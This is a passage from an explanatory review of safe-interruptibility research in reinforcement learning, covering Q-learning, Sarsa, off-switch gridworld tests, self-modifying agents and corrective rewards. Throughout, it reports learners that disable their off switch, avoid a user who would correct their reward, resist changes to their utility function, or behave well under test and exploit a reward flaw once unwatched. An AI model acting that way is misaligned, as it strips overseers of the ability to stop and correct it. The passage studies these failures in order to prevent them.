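| Evolution strategies | reality | works honestly | exploits | 2.7 |

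An agent that always worked honestly and preferred reality to the simulation would earn an average reward of 1.8. Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa do far worse because they keep trying to exploit the flaw in reality, and the supervisor stops them every time. Empirical Sarsa accounts for the supervisor's response and retreats to the simulation, where nobody intervenes. Evolution strategies find the highest-reward policy, which is to behave well in the test and exploit the flaw outside it, but they need orders of magnitude more training than the other methods.

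Langlois and Everitt suggest that Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa may be preferable here despite their low rewards, because they make the flaw in the reward obvious to the supervisor. This is a good argument as long as someone is watching. But a learner that ignores oversight doesn't learn to behave better from it, and would immediately exploit the flaw if the supervisor left.

They also tested the algorithms on slightly simplified versions of two tasks from Leike and colleagues. One was the warehouse with the button. The other, "whisky and gold", tests whether a learner will damage itself. The learner earns a reward of 50 for reaching a gold coin. It can earn another 5 by drinking a flask of whisky on the way, but after it drinks, 90% of its moves are random.

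| Algorithm | Disables the off switch? | Drinks the whisky? |
|---|---|---|
| Q-learning, Virtual Sarsa | no | yes |
| Empirical Sarsa, evolution strategies | yes | no |

No algorithm did what the designer wanted in both tasks. Q-learning values drinking the whisky as though the agent would still walk straight to the gold afterwards, just as it values cleaning as though nobody would stop the agent. Leike and colleagues had likewise found that Rainbow drank the whisky when trained with Q-learning's update rule but learned not to with Sarsa's. With three-step targets, however, Rainbow quickly learned to avoid the whisky even under Q-learning's rule.

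A designer can get both results right by recording actions differently in the two cases. If the software records the move that the drunken learner intended, Q-learning treats the random moves as part of the environment and learns to avoid the whisky. For the supervisor's interruptions, the software can still record the action that was executed. Someone must therefore decide in advance which changes to its behaviour the learner should take into account. The method also works only if the modification depends on the action the policy picks at that moment, so a supervisor who judges the whole policy, as in the simulation task, cannot be treated as part of the environment in this way.

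Policy-gradient methods are harder to classify. In a further test, Langlois and Everitt gave learners three actions, worth 1, 0 and −1, and made each action less likely to occur the more the policy favoured it. Q-learning and both versions of Sarsa always chose the action worth 1 and averaged −0.46. Evolution strategies learned to favour the worst action, which made the best one occur more often, and averaged 0.55. REINFORCE, a basic policy-gradient method, split its choices almost evenly between the actions worth 1 and 0 and averaged −0.54, lower than any other algorithm. It learns from the rewards it receives, but it adjusts its policy as if the policy had produced the actions. This complication doesn't affect the calculation for the bread robot, because nobody interferes with the choice between cleaning and blocking. In general, though, a policy-gradient method may not find the best response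 to its supervisor. Langlois and Everitt left a precise account of how policy-gradient methods behave to later work.

### Agents that can change themselves

Drinking the whisky is a simple case of an agent changing its own later behaviour. *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) studies the general problem for idealised agents that know such changes are possible. At every step, the agent acts in the world and chooses either its policy or its *utility function* for the next step. A utility function scores what has happened so far, and reward is a special case.

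Everitt and colleagues compare three ways of valuing what follows an action:

| Value function | Judges the future by | Assumes future actions come from | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hedonistic | the future utility function | either policy | lives only to protect its easy score |
| Ignorant | the current utility function | the current policy | damages itself by accident |
| Realistic | the current utility function | the future policy | resists correction |

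In one example, an agent that plays chess through a text interface discovers a command that would set its utility to 1 whatever happens. A hedonistic agent gives this command. It then expects a total utility of 1/(1 − γ), the highest possible, which is 10 when the discount factor γ is 0.9. It has no more reason to play chess. In the worst case, such an agent would care only about surviving to keep its score, and could be hard to stop.

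An ignorant agent is indifferent to the command that changes its utility function. It judges the future by its present aim of winning and forecasts that it will play as well after the change as before, so it may give the command or not. A realistic agent forecasts that after the change it would have no reason to choose good moves. It would then win less often, which is worse by its present aim, so it leaves its utility function alone. Everitt and colleagues prove that if a realistic agent starts with the best policy, every policy it later adopts will choose equally good actions, as judged by its original utility function.

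They conclude that an agent able to modify itself should be built to anticipate the consequences. But they also note that if such an agent has the wrong utility function, it will resist its designers' attempts to replace that function, for the same reason that it won't replace the function on its own. It may also switch off its own exploration, since exploring usually lowers the utility it expects.

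The ignorant forecast resembles Q-learning's and the realistic one resembles Sarsa's, but the match is not exact because the 2016 framework doesn't count either algorithm's ordinary updates as self-modification. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019) draws the connection more directly, and suggests that some variants of Sarsa may naturally take future changes in behaviour into account, while Q-learning may naturally ignore them.

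The paper also considers changes to the reward function that come from a user. In its example, an agent is meant to gather diamonds, but its reward function mistakenly rewards gathering rocks. If the agent passes the user, the user corrects the mistake. Suppose the agent always evaluates the future by its current reward function. If it foresees that a correction would change its later actions, it avoids the user and gathers rocks. If it instead plans as though its current reward function would govern all its later actions, it has no reason to avoid the user, and it gathers diamonds after the correction.

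The 2016 paper treats the ignorant forecast as a defect, while the later one treats it as a possible solution, because they consider different dangers. According to *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*, the choice depends on whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. The whisky and off-switch examples involve the same choice on a smaller scale.

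### Learning from another learner's interruptions

Q-learning is unaffected by an interruption only if the interruption can be treated as one of the learner's own actions. When several learners share an environment, each learner's actions and interruptions are part of the environment for the others, so interrupting one learner can affect what the others learn.

*Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with two self-driving cars on a narrow road. Adam rides in the front car and Bob in the one behind. Both cars earn reward for making fast progress and lose a little for driving too close to the car ahead. Adam often takes over and brakes, which slows both cars, but he doesn't dare to when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely, even though Bob has never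 interrupted it. Adam's controls still work, but when it snows and he needs to slow down, braking is dangerous because Bob's car is too close.

A single learner meets the standard if it comes to act as well as it would if nobody were going to interrupt it again. This standard is hard to apply to a group of learners, because the best policy for each one depends on what the others do. El Mhamdi and colleagues propose *dynamic safe interruptibility*, which requires that the learners still explore everything and that the frequency of interruptions doesn't affect how a learner updates its estimates from a given state and action. Interruptions may still make some situations more common than others, so they can tip a group towards one stable pattern of behaviour over another.

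Whether Q-learning meets this standard depends on what each learner can observe. Suppose two learners, *a* and *b*, each choose 0 or 1 in every round of a game, and both earn 1 if their choices match. Left alone, *b* would choose 0 in 80% of rounds. If *a* keeps estimates only for its own actions, it values 0 at 0.8 and 1 at 0.2, so it chooses 0. An operator then starts forcing *b* to choose 1 in half of all rounds. Because *b* now chooses 0 in only 40% of rounds, *a*'s estimates move to 0.4 and 0.6, and *a* switches to 1 even though the operator never interrupted *a*. El Mhamdi and colleagues use a game of this kind to prove that such *independent learners* fail the standard even with Q-learning.

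*Joint action learners*, which observe everyone's actions and keep an estimate for each combination, meet this condition. In the game, *a* would learn that matching choices earn 1 and different choices earn 0, and interruptions don't change these estimates. However, if *a* chooses its action by predicting what *b* will do, interruptions can still affect its choice through that prediction. Learning an estimate for every combination also becomes much harder as the number of learners grows.

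For independent learners, El Mhamdi and colleagues suggest signalling to every learner when any of them has been interrupted, so that all of them can discard that step. They prove that this restores dynamic safe interruptibility under their model of interruptions. In the game, *a* would then learn only from rounds in which *b* chose freely, and its estimates would return to 0.8 and 0.2. However, the learners can lose much of their experience this way. If ten learners are each interrupted independently on 10% of steps, all of them have to discard about 65% of their steps.

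## When interruptions leave no lasting mark: the theorems and their tests

The Q-learning robot in the bread factory leaves its switch alone because its estimates describe a day on which nobody stops it. Orseau and Armstrong proved a general version of this result in 2016, along with a definition of what it means for a learner to be safely interruptible. Newspapers described the paper as "Google's big red button" for stopping dangerous AI, which El Mhamdi and colleagues call misleading. They point out that installing a kill switch is easy, and that the hard part is training a learner that doesn't learn to avoid it. (The word also has a broader use. In *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), "interruptibility" means that operators can pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's actions, and that the agent can't tamper with the means of doing so.)

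### How the learner hands over control

Orseau and Armstrong's interruption scheme has three parts. The *initiation function* I determines when to interrupt, by mapping the history so far to a number between 0 and 1. It might return 1 when a sensor detects that a robot is on the edge of a cliff, or when an operator sends a signal by remote control, and 0 at all other times. The learner follows the *interruption policy*, written π^INT, during the interruption, which might make the robot step back from the cliff or stand still. Finally, θ is an upper limit on the probability that an interruption takes effect. It can change over time, so θ_t is its value at step t, and the probability of an interruption at that step is θ_t times I.

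If the learner would otherwise follow a policy π, it now follows a mixture of the two policies:

$$\text{INT}^\theta(\pi)(a \mid h) = \theta_t I(h)\,\pi^{\text{INT}}(a \mid h) + \big(1 - \theta_t I(h)\big)\,\pi(a \mid h)$$

Here h is the history so far, and the formula gives the probability of each action a. Orseau and Armstrong call the mixture an *interruptible policy* and π its *base policy*. Suppose the bread robot's own policy is to carry on cleaning and the interruption policy is to stop. If the supervisor has pressed the switch, so that I is 1, and θ is 0.9, the robot stops with probability 0.9 and carries on with probability 0.1.

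Orseau and Armstrong note that θ and I are part of the agent and determine how likely it is to hand over control once somebody has pressed the button, not how often people press it. A θ of 0.9 therefore means that the robot's own software ignores one press in ten. The software draws again at every step, so an operator who holds the button down will usually interrupt the robot quickly. At θ = 0.9, the robot would ignore the button for three steps in a row only one time in a thousand. The proofs depend on the button sometimes failing.

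### The standard the learner has to meet

Two base policies could reasonably be called the best. The *optimal policy* earns the most reward if nobody ever interrupts, and the *int-optimal policy* earns the most if the interruptions continue. In the bread factory, when the supervisor stops the robot on half the days, the optimal policy is to clean and the int-optimal policy is to block the switch. Orseau and Armstrong want the learner to arrive at the optimal policy despite being interrupted while it learns, whereas a designer who cared only about reward would want the int-optimal one.

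Their test works like this. Let the learner run with interruptions, so that they affect everything it sees and learns. Then pick a step t and imagine that nobody interrupts it from that step on. Work out how much the learner's base policy would earn from there, and how much the optimal policy would earn from the same point:

$$\text{gap}_t = V^{\pi^\mu}(h_t) - V^{\pi}(h_t)$$

In this formula, π^μ is the optimal policy and h_t is the history that the interrupted learner has produced. A base policy is *safely interruptible* if, for every initiation function and interruption policy, some choice of θ_t that rises to 1 makes this gap shrink to zero as t grows. The strong version requires the gap itself to go to zero, while the weak version requires this only of its average over all the steps so far, so the learner may still have lapses as long as they become rare enough.

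Both policies start from the same history because some mistakes can't be undone. If an interruption leaves a robot in a ditch, the fair comparison is with an optimal robot in the same ditch. θ must rise to 1 because, if it were fixed at 0, the button would do nothing and any learner that masters the task would pass.

The definition doesn't limit how long the gap may take to close, so a learner could avoid the button for its first million steps and still be safely interruptible. The definition also doesn't require the learner to earn much reward while the interruptions last.

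An easy way to meet the standard is to train the learner without interruptions, stop the training, and only then connect the button. The policy can no longer change, so it can't adapt to the button. Orseau and Armstrong acknowledge this, but they are interested in a learner that has to keep adapting to a changing environment while people interrupt it.

### A task with two states

They construct a task with two states and a discount of 0.5 to show that the int-optimal policy fails even the weak version. In the first state, action *a* earns 1 and leads to the second state, while action *b* earns 0.9 and leaves the learner where it is. In the second state, *a* earns 1 and *b* earns 0. Interruptions happen only in the second state, where they force the learner to take *b*.

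Without interruptions, the best policy is always to take *a*. It earns 1 at every step, which is worth

$$1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + \dots = 2$$

Now suppose that interruptions take effect with probability θ. A learner that starts with *a* still earns 1 on its first step, but it earns 1 on the second step only if no interruption takes effect. From the third step on it can earn at most 1 per step, which is worth 0.5 at the start. The value of this policy is therefore less than

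$$1 + 0.5\,(1-\theta) + 0.5 = 2 - 0.5\,\theta$$

At θ = 0.5 this limit is 1.75, and it is lower for any larger θ. The limit is also higher than it needs to be, because it ignores every interruption after the second step. A learner that always takes *b* never enters the second state, so nobody interrupts it, and it earns 0.9 at every step, which is worth 1.8.

The int-optimal learner therefore gives up a tenth of its reward at every step to avoid the only place where it can be interrupted. Orseau and Armstrong state the result for θ of at least 0.5, but the same formula shows that *b* is better as soon as θ exceeds 0.4. If the interruptions then ended for good, this learner would keep earning 1.8 instead of 2. The gap would stay at 0.2 however long the learner ran, so the average gap wouldn't shrink either.

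### Q-learning, Sarsa and Safe Sarsa

In this task, Q-learning settles on *a*. Both states are worth 2 under the best policy, so the learner's estimates in the first state converge to 1 + 0.5 × 2 = 2 for *a* and 0.9 + 0.5 × 2 = 1.9 for *b*. Neither estimate depends on θ. When an interruption forces the learner to take *b* in the second state, only the estimate for *b* in that state changes.

El Mhamdi and colleagues explain the general reason. Q-learning updates its estimates using only the state, the action, the reward and the next state. Given the state and the action, the reward and the next state don't depend on θ, so interruptions can change how often the learner tries an action but not what it learns from each try. By an older theorem, Q-learning's estimates converge to the correct values if it keeps trying every action in every state forever. If the learner also explores less and less,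 its behaviour converges to the optimal policy. Orseau and Armstrong therefore conclude that Q-learning is safely interruptible in the strong sense, provided that the interruptions still let it explore enough.

Sarsa's record also includes the next action, which the interruption may have chosen. Its estimates converge to values that satisfy a different equation:

$$Q(s,a) = r + \gamma\,\mathbb{E}_{s'}\Big[\theta I(s')\,Q(s',a^{\text{INT}}) + \big(1-\theta I(s')\big)\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\Big]$$

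Here 𝔼 denotes the average over possible next states s′, and a^INT is the action that the interruption imposes. In the two-state task, suppose θ is close to 1. The second state is then worth at most about 1, because the learner earns no reward there and the discount halves the future value, which can't exceed 2. Taking *a* in the first state is therefore worth at most about 1.5, while always taking *b* is worth 1.8. Sarsa settles on *b*, so it fails even the weak version of the standard.

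Orseau and Armstrong repair Sarsa with one change and call the result Safe Sarsa. The update uses an action drawn from the learner's own policy instead of the action the learner actually takes next. When the supervisor switches the bread robot off after an hour of cleaning, Sarsa's target is 1, but Safe Sarsa's draw will normally be "carry on", which gives a target of 4. If the robot explores on 10% of its choices by picking one of the two actions at random, the draw will be "stop" one time in twenty and the average target will be 3.85. This rises to 4 as exploration fades. The target no longer depends on θ, so the existing proof that uninterrupted Sarsa converges also works for Safe Sarsa. The repair is simple to implement, because the software can make the same kind of draw at every step and doesn't have to detect interruptions.

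The proofs for both algorithms also assume that the task has a finite number of states and actions, and that the learner can get from any state to any other. The second assumption suits a robot that someone resets every morning better than one that can fall off a cliff and never return. The learner must also store a separate estimate for every action in every state, which excludes the neural networks that most current systems use.

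The reward must also not depend on whether an interruption took place. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) deliberately uses a reward that does, in order to train simulated robots to avoid emergency stops. The reward is −1 for each stop and 0 for every other step. The paper's method, RIFT, is off-policy and related to Q-learning, but it still learns to avoid stops because the penalty is in the reward itself. In one task, the supervisor stops a landing craft if it descends too fast near the ground. An earlier method that only tries to avoid stops learned to stay away from the ground altogether. RIFT, which also keeps the learner close to its starting policy, learned to land.

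### Why the button must sometimes fail

A learner can't keep trying every action if the switch always stops it. Suppose the bread factory's supervisor switches the robot off after the first hour of cleaning every day, and all the robot's estimates start at 0. The robot never gets to continue past the first hour, so its estimate for continuing stays at 0. Q-learning then values cleaning at 1, which is 1 for the first hour plus 0 for continuing. Blocking the switch lets the robot clean for three hours, which Q-learning values at 3, so the robot blocks it. If the supervisor came on only nine days out of ten, the same algorithm would leave the switch alone, because on the tenth day it could learn what continuing is worth.

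Keeping θ below 1 solves this problem. Once in a while the robot ignores the supervisor and discovers what it would have earned. But the designer also wants a button that works, so θ has to approach 1, slowly enough to leave room for exploration. Orseau and Armstrong give two schedules that achieve this. One depends on n, the number of times the learner has visited the current state, and the other on t, the total number of steps:

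$$\varepsilon = \frac{c}{\sqrt n},\quad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\sqrt n} \qquad\text{or}\qquad \varepsilon = \frac{c}{\log t},\quad \theta = 1 - \frac{c'}{\log t}$$

In these formulas, ε is the probability that the learner explores, and c and c′ are constants that are above 0 and at most 1. With c′ = 1, the robot ignores the following share of button presses:

| Visits to the state (n) or total steps (t) | First schedule | Second schedule |
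|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10% | 22% |
| 10,000 | 1% | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 1,000,000,000 | 0.003% | 5% |

The button is least reliable at the beginning, when the robot is untrained and most likely to need interrupting. On the first visit to a state, the first schedule gives θ = 0, so the robot ignores the button. A smaller c′ makes the button more reliable throughout but gives the robot proportionally fewer chances to explore.

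The square roots are there for a reason. Suppose that a state has four actions, that the operator presses the button on every visit, and that c and c′ are both 1. For the robot to try a particular action that it currently rates low, it has to ignore the button and also happen to explore that action. On the nth visit, the probability of this is

$$\frac{1}{\sqrt n} \times \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{\sqrt n} = \frac{1}{4n}$$

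Over the first million visits, these probabilities add up to about 3.6 expected tries. The sum grows without limit, as the proof requires, but very slowly. If ε and 1 − θ both shrank like 1/n instead, the probability would be 1/(4n²), and the expected number of tries over infinitely many visits would be only 0.41. The robot might then never try the action, and so never correct a mistaken estimate.

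A guarantee that depends on three or four tries per million visits is of little practical use. El Mhamdi and colleagues agree that these rates are very slow, but the rates are designed for the worst case, in which the operator tries to interrupt at every step, and they expect that faster schedules could be used in practice. The bread factory example supports this. If the supervisor comes in on only half of the days, the robot can learn what happens when it carries on during the other half, so the switch can work every time.

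However, this depends on what the robot can observe. If its state includes whether the supervisor has pressed the switch, "switch pressed" is a separate state in which the robot never acts freely, and its estimates for that state stay at 0. After an hour of cleaning, the robot is in that state half the time and in a state worth 3 the other half. Q-learning therefore values cleaning at 1 + 1.5 = 2.5, which is less than 3, and the robot blocks the switch again. A designer who wants a button that always works should keep the button out of the learner's observations, or give the learner some other way to find out what it would have earned. Orseau and Armstrong leave open whether θ could approach 1 faster in general without losing the guarantee.

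### An ideal agent, and interruptions on a timetable

Orseau and Armstrong also extend the result to an idealised agent that can learn any deterministic environment a computer could simulate. They start from an agent designed by Tor Lattimore and Hutter, because Hutter's AIXI can fail to become optimal even in the long run without extra exploration. Lattimore and Hutter's agent works through a numbered list of possible environments, acts optimally for the first one that fits everything it has seen, and occasionally explores at random for a while. At step t, the original agent starts exploring with probability 1/t. With that probability, θ could grow only as slowly as 1 − 1/log(log t), and the agent would still ignore about 38% of button presses after a million steps. Orseau and Armstrong raise the probability to about 1/(2√t), which allows θ to grow as 1 − 1/log(t + 1) and reduces that share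 to about 7%. They prove that the modified agent is safely interruptible in the weak sense. The agent acts on a wrong environment only until it gets a long enough stretch of uninterrupted exploration to rule that environment out, and such stretches keep occurring. No computer could run this agent, but they offer it as a counterexample to the worry that a superintelligent agent would resist being shut down, though what it implies for advanced systems is disputed.

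Scheduled interruptions remain an open problem. Suppose somebody shuts the warehouse robot down for an hour every night at two o'clock. The owner doesn't want the robot to resist, but does want it to put its box down at five to two so that it doesn't stop in the doorway still holding it. A learner that acts as if nobody will interrupt it again has no reason to prepare. Orseau and Armstrong say that scheduled interruptions, and those that come with advance notice, may require a completely different solution.

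### The cart-pole experiment

In early 2017, Richard Möhn's *(Non-)Interruptibility of Sarsa(λ) and Q-Learning* tested both algorithms on cart-pole, a standard exercise in which the learner pushes a cart left or right to balance a pole on top of it. The learner gets a reward of 1 for every step the pole stays up. In the interrupted version, the episode also ended whenever the cart moved more than 1.0 units to the right of the centre, so a learner that had come to avoid interruptions should keep further left. Möhn trained each learner from scratch 156 times in each version, each time for 200 episodes of up to 500 steps.

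Möhn first reported a clear effect. Interrupted Sarsa spent four to six times as many steps on the left of the centre as uninterrupted Sarsa, and interrupted Q-learning spent two to three times as many as its uninterrupted version. But Stuart Armstrong and Patrick LaVictoire found flaws in his method. Möhn had counted the steps that the cart spent within one unit of the centre on each side. If an uninterrupted cart crossed the line at 1.0 and later came back, he also counted its steps after the return, many of which would be on the right. An interrupted cart had no such steps, because its episode ended at the line. So even if two learners behaved identically up to the line, the interrupted one would have seemed to prefer the left.

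Möhn added a note to the page that his conclusions "appear not to hold up". The results also varied a lot from run to run. He lists ten comparisons between an interrupted and an uninterrupted learner, of which seven show a shift to the left and three a shift to the right.

He then repeated the study with ten times as much data and left out everything that happened after the cart first crossed the line. The table gives the cart's average position, with negative numbers meaning left of the centre. The standard deviations in brackets measure how widely the position varied.

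| Learner | Uninterrupted | Interrupted | Shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarsa | −0.056 (0.450) | −0.116 (0.374) | −0.060 |
| Q-learning | −0.074 (0.485) | −0.160 (0.394) | −0.087 |

Both learners stayed slightly further to the left when they were interrupted, as expected if they had learned to avoid the line. But the shifts are less than a fifth of the standard deviation in the uninterrupted version, and Möhn doesn't estimate how much the averages would vary if he retrained the learners. Since the direction of the shift had differed between his earlier runs, these shifts could be due to chance. He says he ended up with more questions than answers, and he lists his own programming mistakes as one possible explanation.

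Even if the shift is real, it doesn't contradict the theorem about Q-learning. The interruption ended the episode instead of imposing an action, so a Q-learner should also learn that crossing the line leads to less reward, just as the bread robot did when the software recorded the shutdown as an event in the world. In the code for the first version, the learners also explored at a constant rate of 10%, approximated their values with a formula instead of storing one for each state, and started from scratch after 200 episodes. The theorem covers none of these conditions. Möhn lists Orseau and Armstrong's scheme, with a rising θ and fading exploration, as still to be tried. His experiment is therefore weak evidence that ordinary learners come to avoid interruptions, and it doesn't test the proposed remedy.

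### The off-switch test and its repeats

Leike and colleagues built a more direct test later in 2017, the simulated warehouse with the off-switch button. The cell that interrupts the learner is in a narrow corridor, where people often have to stop the learner to keep it from hitting other workers. The button is off the direct path, so a learner that uses it is easy to recognise by its detour.

Leike and colleagues judged the result by a second score, hidden from the learner, that counts the ordinary reward only in episodes without an interruption. By this measure, using the button only wastes steps. They warn that the score only approximates safe interruptibility. It would fail if the learner could tell in advance whether it would be interrupted, and it could introduce its own bias if used as a training objective.

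A2C, which came to use the button, and Rainbow, which didn't, both had small neural networks and trained for a million steps. Rainbow at first explored on every step, then reduced this to 1% of steps over the first 900,000, which roughly imitates the fading exploration in the theorem. A2C's detour made a difference of only 4 points in the plotted scores, so a change in behaviour that matters a great deal for safety can have almost no effect on the score.

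The result shows that A2C can learn to disable an off switch, but not how often it does. Leike and colleagues trained each learner 20 times with different random numbers and discarded the worst-performing quarter of the runs, because A2C was unstable. If they ranked the runs by reward, they would have been more likely to discard those in which A2C never discovered the button. Rainbow's result is encouraging because the theorem doesn't cover neural networks. But the learner got through the corridor half of the time, so it could explore without ever having to ignore an interruption. The test therefore doesn't measure the drawbacks of keeping θ below 1.

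Langlois and Everitt repeated the test in 2021 with learners that store a separate estimate for every state and action, as the theorems assume. In the original layout, an interrupted learner stays in the same cell, so whether it can move depends on what happened earlier. Their only change to the layout was to add a cell beside the corridor and hold interrupted learners there, so that a learner's position alone determines what can happen to it. According to their appendix, all ten training runs of each algorithm ended with the behaviour described in the previous section: only Q-learning and Virtual Sarsa, which works like Safe Sarsa, did not press the button.

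Two details show how far this is from the conditions of the theorems. The proofs require a learning rate that shrinks over time. Langlois and Everitt used such a rate in their other tasks, but here it was extremely slow to register how costly a permanent interruption is, so they fixed the rate at 0.1. Their plots, which cover 15 runs of each algorithm, also show Virtual Sarsa becoming more likely to disable the switch towards the end of training. They think this is probably an artefact of the fixed learning rate, and they saw individual runs switch back and forth between the two strategies. Safe Sarsa's guarantee might therefore be less dependable in practice than Q-learning's, at least with a fixed rate. (The paper is inconsistent about the length of the runs, which it gives as 100 million steps in the main text and 10 million in the appendix.)

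There seems to be no published repeat of the off-switch test from 2025 or 2026. The closest recent work, *Interruption-Aware Recurrent Reinforcement Learning for UAS Navigation Under Temporary Overrides* (Conrad, Panda and colleagues, 2026), concerns a different kind of mark that an interruption can leave. It simulates a drone flying to a destination through other air traffic. The drone's sensors have limited range and its information about other aircraft is often out of date, so its policy relies on a memory that summarises its observations so far. Sometimes a remote pilot or an automatic safety system takes over the steering and later hands it back.

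During the takeover, the memory keeps updating as the drone follows a path that the policy didn't choose. Conrad and colleagues found that the memory then held less usable information about the task, and that the drone was more likely to collide after the policy regained control. They suggest that the problem sustains itself, because the disturbed memory changes how the drone steers, and the resulting path disturbs the memory further. The proofs for Q-learning and Sarsa don't cover this problem because they assume a learner that always sees the complete state and needs no memory.

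Conrad and colleagues tried three designs that give the policy information about the interruption. The best one reduced collisions after interruptions by 74% compared with a standard policy with memory, and did no harm when nobody interrupted. The drone flew more safely when its policy could take interruptions into account, whereas Safe Sarsa protects a learner by keeping them out of its estimates.

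## Changing the reward or the record so that interruption costs nothing

At p = 1/2, the bread robot trained with Sarsa blocks its switch because it estimates from its records that ordinary cleaning is worth 2.5 a day and blocking is worth 3. Safe Sarsa corrects this by changing the learning rule. Designers can also change the rule's inputs by editing the record of an interruption or its reward.

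### Deleting the interrupted days

The simplest edit is to discard the record of every day on which the supervisor used the switch. The remaining cleaning days all return 4, so the robot values cleaning at 4 and leaves the switch alone. This works because the deliveries don't depend on the robot's behaviour. Without the interruption, a stopped day would also have returned 4, so the remaining days are a fair sample. The developers of the self-driving car relied on the same condition when they let the safety driver undo runs that ended through no fault of the car.

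Deletion misleads the learner if people tend to step in when things are going badly. Suppose a delivery robot chooses a route on its first step and gets its reward on the next, discounted by γ. The canal path always earns 1/2. The hill road earns 2/3 on half of its runs and nothing on the other half, when it is icy. The canal path is therefore worth γ/2 and the hill road γ/3. Now an operator stops the robot whenever it reaches ice, and the software deletes the run. Only the hill runs that earned 2/3 stay in the record, so the estimate for the hill road rises to 2γ/3. With a discount of 0.9, the robot values the hill road at 0.6 and the canal path at 0.45, although the hill road is worth only 0.3. It switches to the worse route, where the operator has to stop it more often.

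More experience doesn't correct this error, because the software deletes every new icy run as well. The operator doesn't have to stop all of them, either. If the operator stops a fraction θ of the icy runs, the estimate for the hill road settles at

$$\gamma \times \frac{2/3}{2-\theta}$$

This is more than γ/2 when θ exceeds 2/3. A designer who knew θ could count each surviving icy run 1/(1 − θ) times to make up for the missing ones. At θ = 0.99, however, each surviving run would count a hundred times, which would make the estimate very erratic, and at θ = 1 no icy runs would survive to be counted.

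Deletion also fails in the bread factory if the supervisor stops the robot every day, because no record of cleaning is left, so the robot blocks the switch.

### Cutting the record at the interruption

A less wasteful edit keeps the record up to the interruption and treats the rest of the episode as missing. The learner fills the gap with its own estimate of the reward that would have followed. Pardo and colleagues call this *partial-episode bootstrapping*, and their learner used it to find that the goal was worth 50. They developed the method for time limits but say it is valid whenever an episode ends early for a reason that isn't part of the task.

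When the supervisor switches the bread robot off after an hour, the software records that the robot reached the second hour, which is worth 3. The target for the first hour is then 1 + 3 = 4, the same as on any other day.

This also helps on the hill road, because the record still shows that the robot reached the ice. If the operator sometimes lets the robot continue, it learns that ice is worth 0, and the hill road keeps its correct value of γ/3. If the operator always stops it there, the estimate for ice stays at its starting value. This is harmless if the starting value is 0, but if the designer had set it to 1, the robot would prefer the hill road.

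Pardo and colleagues point out that the method, like all bootstrapping, needs reliable predictions. They suggest starting episodes from varied states so that the learner gets experience in parts of the task it would seldom reach before a cut-off. In the bread factory, that could mean starting the robot in the second hour on some days when no delivery is due.

Results with time limits are encouraging. A simulated one-legged robot trained in episodes of only 200 steps learned to hop for at least a million steps, or about two hours. It learned with PPO, a policy-gradient method that also estimates values, so this remedy isn't limited to Q-learning and Sarsa.

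Bootstrapping at cut-offs also keeps old records usable. Many learners store past steps and learn from them repeatedly. If the store lists cut-offs as true endings, it becomes outdated when the frequency of cut-offs changes. In a grid with a limit of 200 steps, Pardo and colleagues reproduced an earlier finding that a larger store greatly slowed learning. Once they bootstrapped at the time limit, the size of the store made almost no difference. By the same reasoning, a bread robot could keep using its records from a month with many deliveries after the deliveries had stopped.

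The designer still has to decide which endings are part of the task. If the self-driving car's software had treated every takeover as merely the point where the data was cut off, the car would not have learned most of what it did about steering from the takeovers.

### Paying the learner for what it loses

Designers can also leave the shutdown in the record and pay the learner for it. If the bread robot receives a compensatory reward of w whenever the supervisor switches it off after the first hour, then at p = 1/2 cleaning returns an average of

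$$\tfrac12 \times 4 + \tfrac12\,(1+w) = 2.5 + \tfrac{w}{2}$$

If the compensating reward is less than 1, the robot still does better by blocking the switch. Between 1 and 3, using the trolley is no longer worthwhile, but each stop still reduces the robot's reward, so it might learn a way of avoiding stops that sacrifices less reward than the trolley does. At 3, a stopped day returns 4, the same as a full day. Above 3, the robot does better on days when it is switched off. At 5, for example, a stopped day returns 6 and a full day 4, so the robot has a reason to park in the bakers' doorway.

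The right compensation also depends on when the robot is interrupted. After two hours of cleaning, the robot stands to lose only 2, and after three hours only 1. If the designers always gave 3 in compensation, a robot that got itself switched off after the third hour would receive 6 in total. Riedl and Harrison decided against compensation for reasons like these, since the exact amount is hard to compute and must also be attached to the right states.

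Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent rewards*, let the learner's own estimates set the payment. Suppose a learner with policy π and reward R is about to be moved to policy π′ and reward R′. If W is its estimate of the reward to come after the history h, it receives a *corrective reward* at the moment of the change:

$$C = W(\pi, R, h) - W(\pi', R', h)$$

The correction is 3 − 0 = 3 for a shutdown after the first hour and 2 − 0 = 2 for one after the second. The formula also covers a change of job. If the supervisor reassigned the robot to sorting trays after an hour, and the robot expected to earn 5 from that by the end of the day, the correction would be 3 − 5 = −2, so the robot would gain nothing by getting itself reassigned. Armstrong and O'Rourke prove that an agent rewarded this way acts optimally for the old reward until the change and for the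 new reward afterwards.

The main example is a robot at a concert that gives wristbands at the door to guests who are old enough to drink, and later serves drinks at the bar. Half of the guests are old enough, and judging them by their looks is right two times out of three. The robot loses 1 unit of reward if it asks for identification. Humans check 1% of guests, and the robot also loses 1 if they find that it made a mistake. At the bar, it earns 1 for serving a guest who has a wristband. The robot averages about 0.50 per guest if it goes by looks at the door, but 0.99 if it gives everybody a wristband, so it gives them to the teenagers too.

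A corrective reward given between the two jobs subtracts the income the robot expects from the bar. Its choice at the door then depends only on the penalties there, which average 0.003 per guest if it judges guests by their looks and 0.005 if it gives everybody a wristband. The robot therefore judges guests by their looks, and at the bar it still serves anyone with a wristband.

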